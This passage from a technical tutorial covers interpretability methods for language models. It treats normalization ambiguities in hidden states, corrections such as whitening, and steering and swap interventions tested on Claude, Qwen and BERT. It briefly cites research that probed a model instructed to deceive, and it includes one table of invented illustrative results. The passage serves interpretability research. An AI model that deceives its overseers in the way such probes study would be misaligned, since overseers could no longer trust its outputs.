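A good objection to the argument about M is that real models normalize their hidden states, which limits the transformations that leave the output unchanged. RMSNorm divides h by a number proportional to its length. Stretching the second axis tenfold increases the length of (2, 1) from 2.2 to 10.2 but leaves (3, 0) at 3. The divisor would therefore change by a different factor for each query, and no fixed adjustment to the weights could restore all the original probabilities.

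Rotation preserves vector length, so once we move RMSNorm's learned weights, called gains, into the matrices that follow it, we can rotate all the hidden states and adjust the other weights to compensate. We can also multiply all the hidden states by the same number. Neither change affects the ranking of centroids by dot product, cosine or distance. The tenfold stretch is therefore not a real ambiguity for hidden states taken before normalization in an RMSNorm model.

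Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, so adding the same number to every entry of h has no effect on the model. However, this shift can change the dot product of h with a centroid. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting each vector's mean before taking the dot product.

The gains cause a larger problem at the output layer. Let r be a hidden state after the division, and let G be the diagonal matrix of gains. The logit is

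(Gr)·u = r·(Gu).

A model can apply the normalization gains to the hidden state, or a researcher can move them into the unembedding vectors without changing any logit or the text the model produces. But the centroids of Gr and r give different scores, as in the derivation with M = G. Suppose only two entries matter in much longer normalized vectors, and their gains are 1 and 10. Before the gains are applied, those entries are (2, 1) in the hidden state, (1, 0.5) in the centroid of class A, and (3, 0) in the centroid of class B. A then scores 2.5 and B scores 6, so B ranks first. After the gains are applied to all three vectors, A scores 52 and B still scores 6, so A ranks first.

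Gains can also be far from uniform. In Pythia 12B, Macocco and colleagues found 52 entries with extreme gains, and 16 of these were among the model's 36 outlier dimensions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Reading h before or after the gains are applied could therefore substantially change how much the outlier dimensions contribute. Hidden Calibration uses the vector that the model passes to its output layer, so replicating it requires taking h from the same point.

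Attention heads allow even more freedom, because multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix and W_K by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. Many models encode positions by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys, which restricts this freedom, but Yao and colleagues show that each pair can still have its own scale. They give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so two versions of a model with identical outputs could discard different tokens. Centroids of keys or queries would have the same problem, but the q·k scores that Gao and Gao studied would not, because the model computes them.

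One could also reply that training produces only one set of weights, and we can study their geometry as it is. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that the geometry must stay the same across training runs to be more than a fact about one run. The reply is strongest for prediction. If centroid scores match the model's answers on new queries, the match is real even though an equivalent model might have given different scores. The reply is weaker as a defence of the claim that the model compares h with centroids, since that claim would then depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

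### Comparing the corrections

Researchers can correct the vectors in several ways before comparing them. Centring subtracts the average hidden state. Standardizing also divides each entry by its standard deviation, so that every entry varies equally. Whitening also removes correlations between entries. Scaling every vector to unit length makes the dot product of two vectors equal to the cosine of the angle between them.

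| Correction | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Background shared by all queries | Entries that vary widely still dominate |
| Standardizing | Large averages and unequal spreads, including those due to gains | Result changes if the hidden states are rotated; uninformative entries gain weight |
| Whitening | Dependence on any invertible M | Needs many texts; noise in minor directions gains weight |
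| Unit length | Advantage of long class vectors | Outlier dimensions still dominate |

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting word similarities matched human ratings. Standardizing worked best overall. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions varied too much. Replacing each entry with its rank within the vector helped at every layer, though often less than standardizing. These tests measured word similarity, so they can't establish which correction best predicts a model's answers.

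Whitening is the most attractive option in theory. If C is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the whitened score hᵀC⁻¹c stays the same under every invertible M, with or without centring. But an invertible estimate of C requires more texts than h has entries, which usually means several thousand, and Hidden Calibration uses 16 per class. With so few texts, whitening only the directions in which they vary doesn't help, because it typically places all the texts at equal distances from one another and erases any clusters. A researcher could instead estimate C from unlabelled text, or add a small constant to its diagonal, although the constant makes the score depend on M again.

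Centring also requires choosing how to weight the classes in the average. If 90% of the reviews used to compute it are positive, the average lies close to the positive centroid, and subtracting this average puts many ordinary positive reviews on the negative side. Giving each class equal weight avoids this, and with two classes the dot product then picks the same class as Euclidean distance.

The model's own logits are still the right measure for predicting its next token. These corrections are more useful for finding the correct answer, or for comparing h with class vectors that the researcher built.

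As with the choice of layer, one of these options may look good by luck. Three similarity measures, four treatments of the vectors (none, centring, standardizing and whitening) and 32 layers give 384 possible rankings. If every ranking were no better than chance, each would match the model's answer on about 50 of 100 two-class queries, but the best would match about 65 if their results were independent. Results from real rankings are correlated, so luck would still inflate the best score, but by less.

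The researcher should compute the averages, standard deviations and centroids on one set of queries, choose the measure and layer on another, and test that single choice on a third.

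## Changing a class score to see whether the answer changes

A ranking that passes this test predicts the model's answers on new queries, but the model may not use the ranking to produce them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the Jacobian lens study, compares a score that the model doesn't use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If changing a class score inside the model changes the answer, either the score or something else the edit altered helps produce that answer.

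### Removing, adding and swapping class directions

Each edit below replaces the hidden state h with a new vector h′ at some layer and position, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. The simplest edit removes the component of h along a class vector c:

h′ = h − (h·c / ‖c‖²) c.

The class score h′·c is then zero. To raise the score instead, a researcher adds a multiple of the class vector, which is known as steering:

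h′ = h + αc.

Adding αc to the hidden state raises the class's score by α‖c‖². Both edits also change the score of any other class whose vector isn't at right angles to c. For example, adding αc changes the score of a class with vector e by α(c·e).

A swap exchanges the amounts of two class vectors in h. We first write h as

h = a c_A + b c_B + r,

where r is at right angles to both class vectors. The dot products with c_A and c_B then give two equations for a and b:

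h·c_A = a‖c_A‖² + b(c_A·c_B),

h·c_B = a(c_A·c_B) + b‖c_B‖².

These have a single solution unless the two vectors are parallel. Exchanging a and b gives

h′ = b c_A + a c_B + r = h + (a − b)(c_B − c_A).

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this swap, with Jacobian lens vectors as c_A and c_B.

The coordinates a and b differ from the dot products when the class vectors are not orthogonal. For example, if c_A = (1, 0, 0), c_B = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 0, 4), then a is 3 and b is 0, although the dot product of h with c_B is 1.8.

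| Edit | New hidden state | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 4) | 3 | 1.8 |
| Remove c_A | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| Add 3c_B | (4.8, 2.4, 4) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Swap, with dot products used as a and b | (2.52, 0.96, 4) | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| Swap, with the correct a and b | (1.8, 2.4, 4) | 1.8 | 3 |

Removing A's vector also reduces B's score to zero, and adding B's vector also raises A's score. Using the dot products as coordinates makes the swap too weak, so A still has the higher score. The correct swap exchanges the two scores exactly because the two class vectors have the same length.

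These edits are informative only if the model has more layers to run between the edit and the output layer. Adding enough of u_B − u_A to the vector that the model passes to its output layer always makes label B outscore label A. That follows from how the model computes logits, so it isn't evidence about how the model chose its answer.

### Readable information that a model barely uses

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) turned removal into a general test in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. They removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the classifiers could no longer read the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words and compared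 this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. Classifiers could accurately read where phrases begin and end, but removing that information barely hurt the predictions, so how easily a classifier could read a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on it.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) improved on earlier ways of removing information with a formula that hides a property from every linear classifier in one step, while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Newer models still have a gap between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses, as Tiwari and colleagues found when they removed probe directions from a model instructed to deceive.

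Gurnee and colleagues found such a gap between tasks within a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" across the question.

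Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens readouts about equally often in all four tasks. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The high score for "Spanish" therefore affected the model's answers in the first two tasks but made little or no difference in the other two. A researcher who finds that a model uses a class score in one prompt can't assume that it does so in another.

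### Swapping an unstated fact

The simplest swapping experiment resembles classification. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport and was about to name soccer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in its hidden states at every position in the prompt, and the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this across fourteen categories, each time with a replacement outside the model's ten most likely outputs. The replacement became one of the five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

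The researchers constructed the vector for "Rugby" to make the model more likely to say "Rugby", so getting that answer may show only that the vector works as built. Questions with an unstated intermediate fact are a harder test, because the swapped word isn't the answer. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

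The main test used 50 such questions. For each one, the researchers replaced the intermediate with a random alternative from the same category and checked whether the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output. This happened on 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The edit contained only the two animals, so the model had to get from "ant" to 6 by itself. Swaps with logit lens or tuned lens vectors worked less often in all three models.

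Another experiment used a single edit, replacing "France" with "China", on several questions. The model then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and 48 swaps for each category. The swap worked best for countries, where it produced the intended answer on 42 of 48 trials, and it failed on every trial for number words. Over all 192 trials, it worked on 76 at normal strength and 101 at double strength.

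Most failures occurred where the original concept had a weak score before the edit, as the formula predicts. The size of the change depends on a − b, so the swap does nothing if neither vector is present in h. The model may handle small numbers without these vectors, or the vectors may poorly represent how it stores those numbers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

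### Could the country's vector contain the capital?

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A natural explanation is that the model works out "France" and then looks up "Paris". The vectors for France and Paris might also be similar, perhaps because both contain a general direction for Frenchness. Swapping France for China would then remove some of Paris and add some of Beijing, even if the model never looks up a capital.

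If similarity were the whole explanation, swapping the capitals directly should work just as well at the same layer. Suppose all four vectors have length 1, each country has a cosine of 0.3 with its own capital, and every other pair is at right angles. Let h contain 3 units of the France vector and nothing else relevant.

| Edit | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 |
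| Swap France and China | 0 | 0.9 |
| Swap Paris and Beijing | 0 | 0.9 |

Both swaps have the same effect on the capitals' scores. If later layers only passed these scores on to the output, the two swaps would produce the same answer.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap on Sonnet 4.5 by applying each over different ranges of layers. In successful trials, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier than the answer swap. In the middle layers, swapping the country worked better than swapping the capital. This makes sense if the model has identified the country by then but not the capital. Later layers would then compute the capital from the new country, while a swap of capitals would have little effect because the capital is barely represented yet. Swapping the country no longer works once the model has computed the answer.

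Nanda finds this persuasive for Claude, but his own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B found the opposite: swapping the answer worked better throughout than swapping the intermediate. He suspects that his questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were related in the simple way described above. The similarity explanation may therefore be right for some models and questions, so each new case needs its own comparison.

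In "(4+17)*2+7=", the intermediate results are 21 and 42. When researchers replaced the lens vector for 42 with the one for 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced the vector for 21 with the one for 63, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Similarity can hardly explain why the same vector led to different answers depending on which step it replaced. Swapping the lens vectors for the inputs 4 and 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition without using them.

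### Repeating the swaps with average differences

All these swaps used lens vectors, which Gurnee and colleagues derived from effects on the model's output. To check that the results didn't depend on this choice, they also built vectors by averaging hidden states. For an intermediate such as China, they averaged over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediates, which gives a centroid with the common background removed.

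They split each of these vectors into two parts. The first part was the closest match they could build from 25 lens vectors with positive weights, and it typically explained only 10–15% of the variance. The second part was everything else. The results for 90 questions were:

| Vectors swapped | Intended answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| Part of the centroid built from lens vectors | 61% |
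| Rest of the centroid | 28% |
| Rest of the centroid, with the relevant lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row tests whether the rest of the centroid has its effect because later layers use it to rebuild the concept along the lens vectors. If so, holding the coordinates along those vectors fixed should block the effect, and it mostly did.

Most of a centroid may therefore consist of directions that make its class score more accurate but have little influence on the answer.

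A second check used the same sum on Opus 4.5. The researchers took the average hidden state over prompts where the first result was some other number, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference to h at one layer. This changed the answer only when they did it around 71% of the way through the model. The same edit worked at around 79% for 42, and only in the last few layers for the final answer. Each number reached the top of the lens readout at about the depth where its edit worked. Nanda considers this good evidence against many ways the lens results could be spurious.

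Averages also help with labels that span several tokens. The same paper describes a template lens, which averages the hidden states just before a word would appear, subtracts the overall average and whitens the result. Swapping the template vectors of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors of the names' first tokens did not. Across 112 swaps, the success rate with ordinary lens vectors fell sharply for longer names, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length.

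### Emotion vectors in Claude

Ren and colleagues found that similarity to an emotion vector was associated with the emotion a model named, but they didn't edit any hidden states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured and changed emotion scores, but they studied a different kind of answer.

They obtained each vector by averaging Sonnet 4.5's hidden states over 1,200 of its own stories about one of 171 emotions and removing the common background. Hollowell later applied much the same method to Gemma 2 27B.

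The resulting scores reflected the meaning of a prompt even when it didn't name an emotion. In one test, a user described one of twelve situations, such as the death of a dog or an eviction notice, and the researchers measured the scores just before the model's reply. The vector for the expected emotion generally stood out. But the "loving" vector was active in all twelve situations, perhaps because the model was about to write a sympathetic reply. Emotion scores at that position may therefore partly reflect the coming reply and not only the user's text. In another test, the scores changed as the researchers varied a single number in the prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller.

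To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between the two activities in every ordered pair from a set of 64. They compared the logits for "A" and "B" and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. An activity's Elo score correlated positively with its "blissful" score (0.71) and negatively with its "hostile" score (−0.74).

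They then added an emotion vector at the tokens of half the activities and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the edited activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with its opponent would then win 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. The scores predicted the direction and approximate size of these effects. Across 35 emotions, the higher an emotion's original correlation with the model's preferences, the more adding its vector tended to raise Elo scores (r = 0.85).

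The edits were large. At each of several middle layers, the researchers added a vector half as long as a typical hidden state. A single addition of that size, at right angles to h, turns h by 27 degrees. The experiment is good evidence that these directions can influence a choice between activities, but it does not show whether the model uses them when it chooses an emotion label for a text. Testing that would require a separate experiment with the labels as answers.

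### Edits that work through an inactive path

Editing along a direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen.

Suppose h has two entries. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers don't use it. Changing the second would strongly affect the answer, but it is 0 for every real review, so the model must get its answer from information outside h, such as the hidden state at another position. Let the class direction be v = (1, 1)/√2. Its dot product with h is 0.71 for positive reviews and −0.71 for negative ones, so the score separates the classes perfectly.

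To test this direction, a researcher gives a positive review the score of a negative one:

h′ = (1, 0) − 1.41v = (0, −1).

The second entry is now −1, so the answer may change to "negative". That change would come from activating an entry that is always 0 in practice, so it would not confirm that the model uses the score, even though it appears to. Repeating the edit with the second entry held at 0 would reveal this, because the answer would stay the same.

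Makelov and colleagues found examples of the illusion in GPT-2, including on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also counts some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but still credited the original paper with moving the field forward.

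The dispute is partly about what counts as an illusion. The situation in the two-entry example remains possible under any definition, and a high success rate can't rule it out. Researchers have since had a practical way to find out which path an edit takes: they hold selected coordinates fixed, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the lens coordinates.

### A test for class scores

These experiments suggest how to test a ranking of class scores. As with a readout, the researcher fixes every choice, including the type of edit, before testing on held-out queries. This matters even more for edits than for readouts, because a researcher who tries enough layers and strengths will usually find an edit that changes some answers.

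For each held-out query, the researcher picks a random target class from those the model didn't choose and swaps it with the class the model chose. The invented results below are for 100 texts that a model labels "sad" from a choice of six emotions, with "angry" as the target.

| Edit | Still "sad" | "Angry" | Another emotion | Other output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class swap, normal strength | 38 | 55 | 5 | 2 |
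| Class swap, double strength | 12 | 74 | 8 | 6 |
| Random direction, same length as normal swap | 94 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Random direction, same length as double swap | 71 | 6 | 15 | 8 |

The random edit at double strength changes 29 of the 100 answers, so the number of changed answers would be a poor measure. Only 6 of them change to "angry", while the class swap changes 74 answers to "angry". If an edit only disrupted the model, and the model then picked one of the other five emotions at random, about a fifth of the new emotion labels would be the target.

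Random directions are a weak control, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions may have little effect on the output. A stronger control uses directions that affect the model's output for other reasons. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made a change of equal size along the vector of another concept from the same category. In others, they used hidden states from unrelated text. If the model labels a text "sad", swapping the scores for "proud" and "afraid" should rarely change the answer to "angry".

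Testing several swap strengths shows whether stronger swaps have larger effects. The logit of "angry" minus that of "sad" should rise steadily as the swap gets stronger, starting at strengths that keep the scores within the range seen on real texts. If this logit difference changes only once the edit is several times larger than any natural difference in scores, the model may be responding to a hidden state that it would never produce. The swap should also work best where the original class had a strong score, as it did for countries.

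The label words need a control too because, as Nanda warns, steering can simply make a model more or less likely to say a particular word. The control suggested for emotion prototypes avoids this by having the model answer "A" for sad and "B" for angry. If swapping the vectors for "sad" and "angry" changes the answer from "A" to "B", later layers must have used the emotion to select the letter. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar result with the prompt about repeating or switching a previous choice. Swapping the vectors for the two strategies changed the answer from "A" to "B" in one version of the prompt and from "B" to "A" in the other.

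Even if a readout passes all of these tests, the model may not normally decide by comparing class scores. The edit might act through a path that is normally inactive, or the class direction might be one of several influences on the answer. A flip shows that the direction can change the answer, but the readout claim is that differences in the score usually do. An edit much larger than the natural differences between texts can flip the answer even if those natural differences usually don't.

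A failed test is just as hard to interpret. The edit may have been too weak, as it was for the 25 extra swaps that worked only at double strength, or it may have missed copies of the information. In an experiment on how Qwen 3.6 27B interprets ambiguous sentences, Nanda and his colleagues found that steering at any single position didn't work, but steering at several did. Removing the same directions was largely ineffective. Nanda points out that a lens vector only approximates the model's own direction, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies the error in the vector.

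The result can depend on how the question uses the class. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. They then asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the early workspace layers, 38–54% of the way through the model, left the model's ability to name France almost unchanged. But when the task was to avoid France, the same edit made the model about five times as likely to answer "France". Testing only the first question would have suggested that the vector had no function at those layers.
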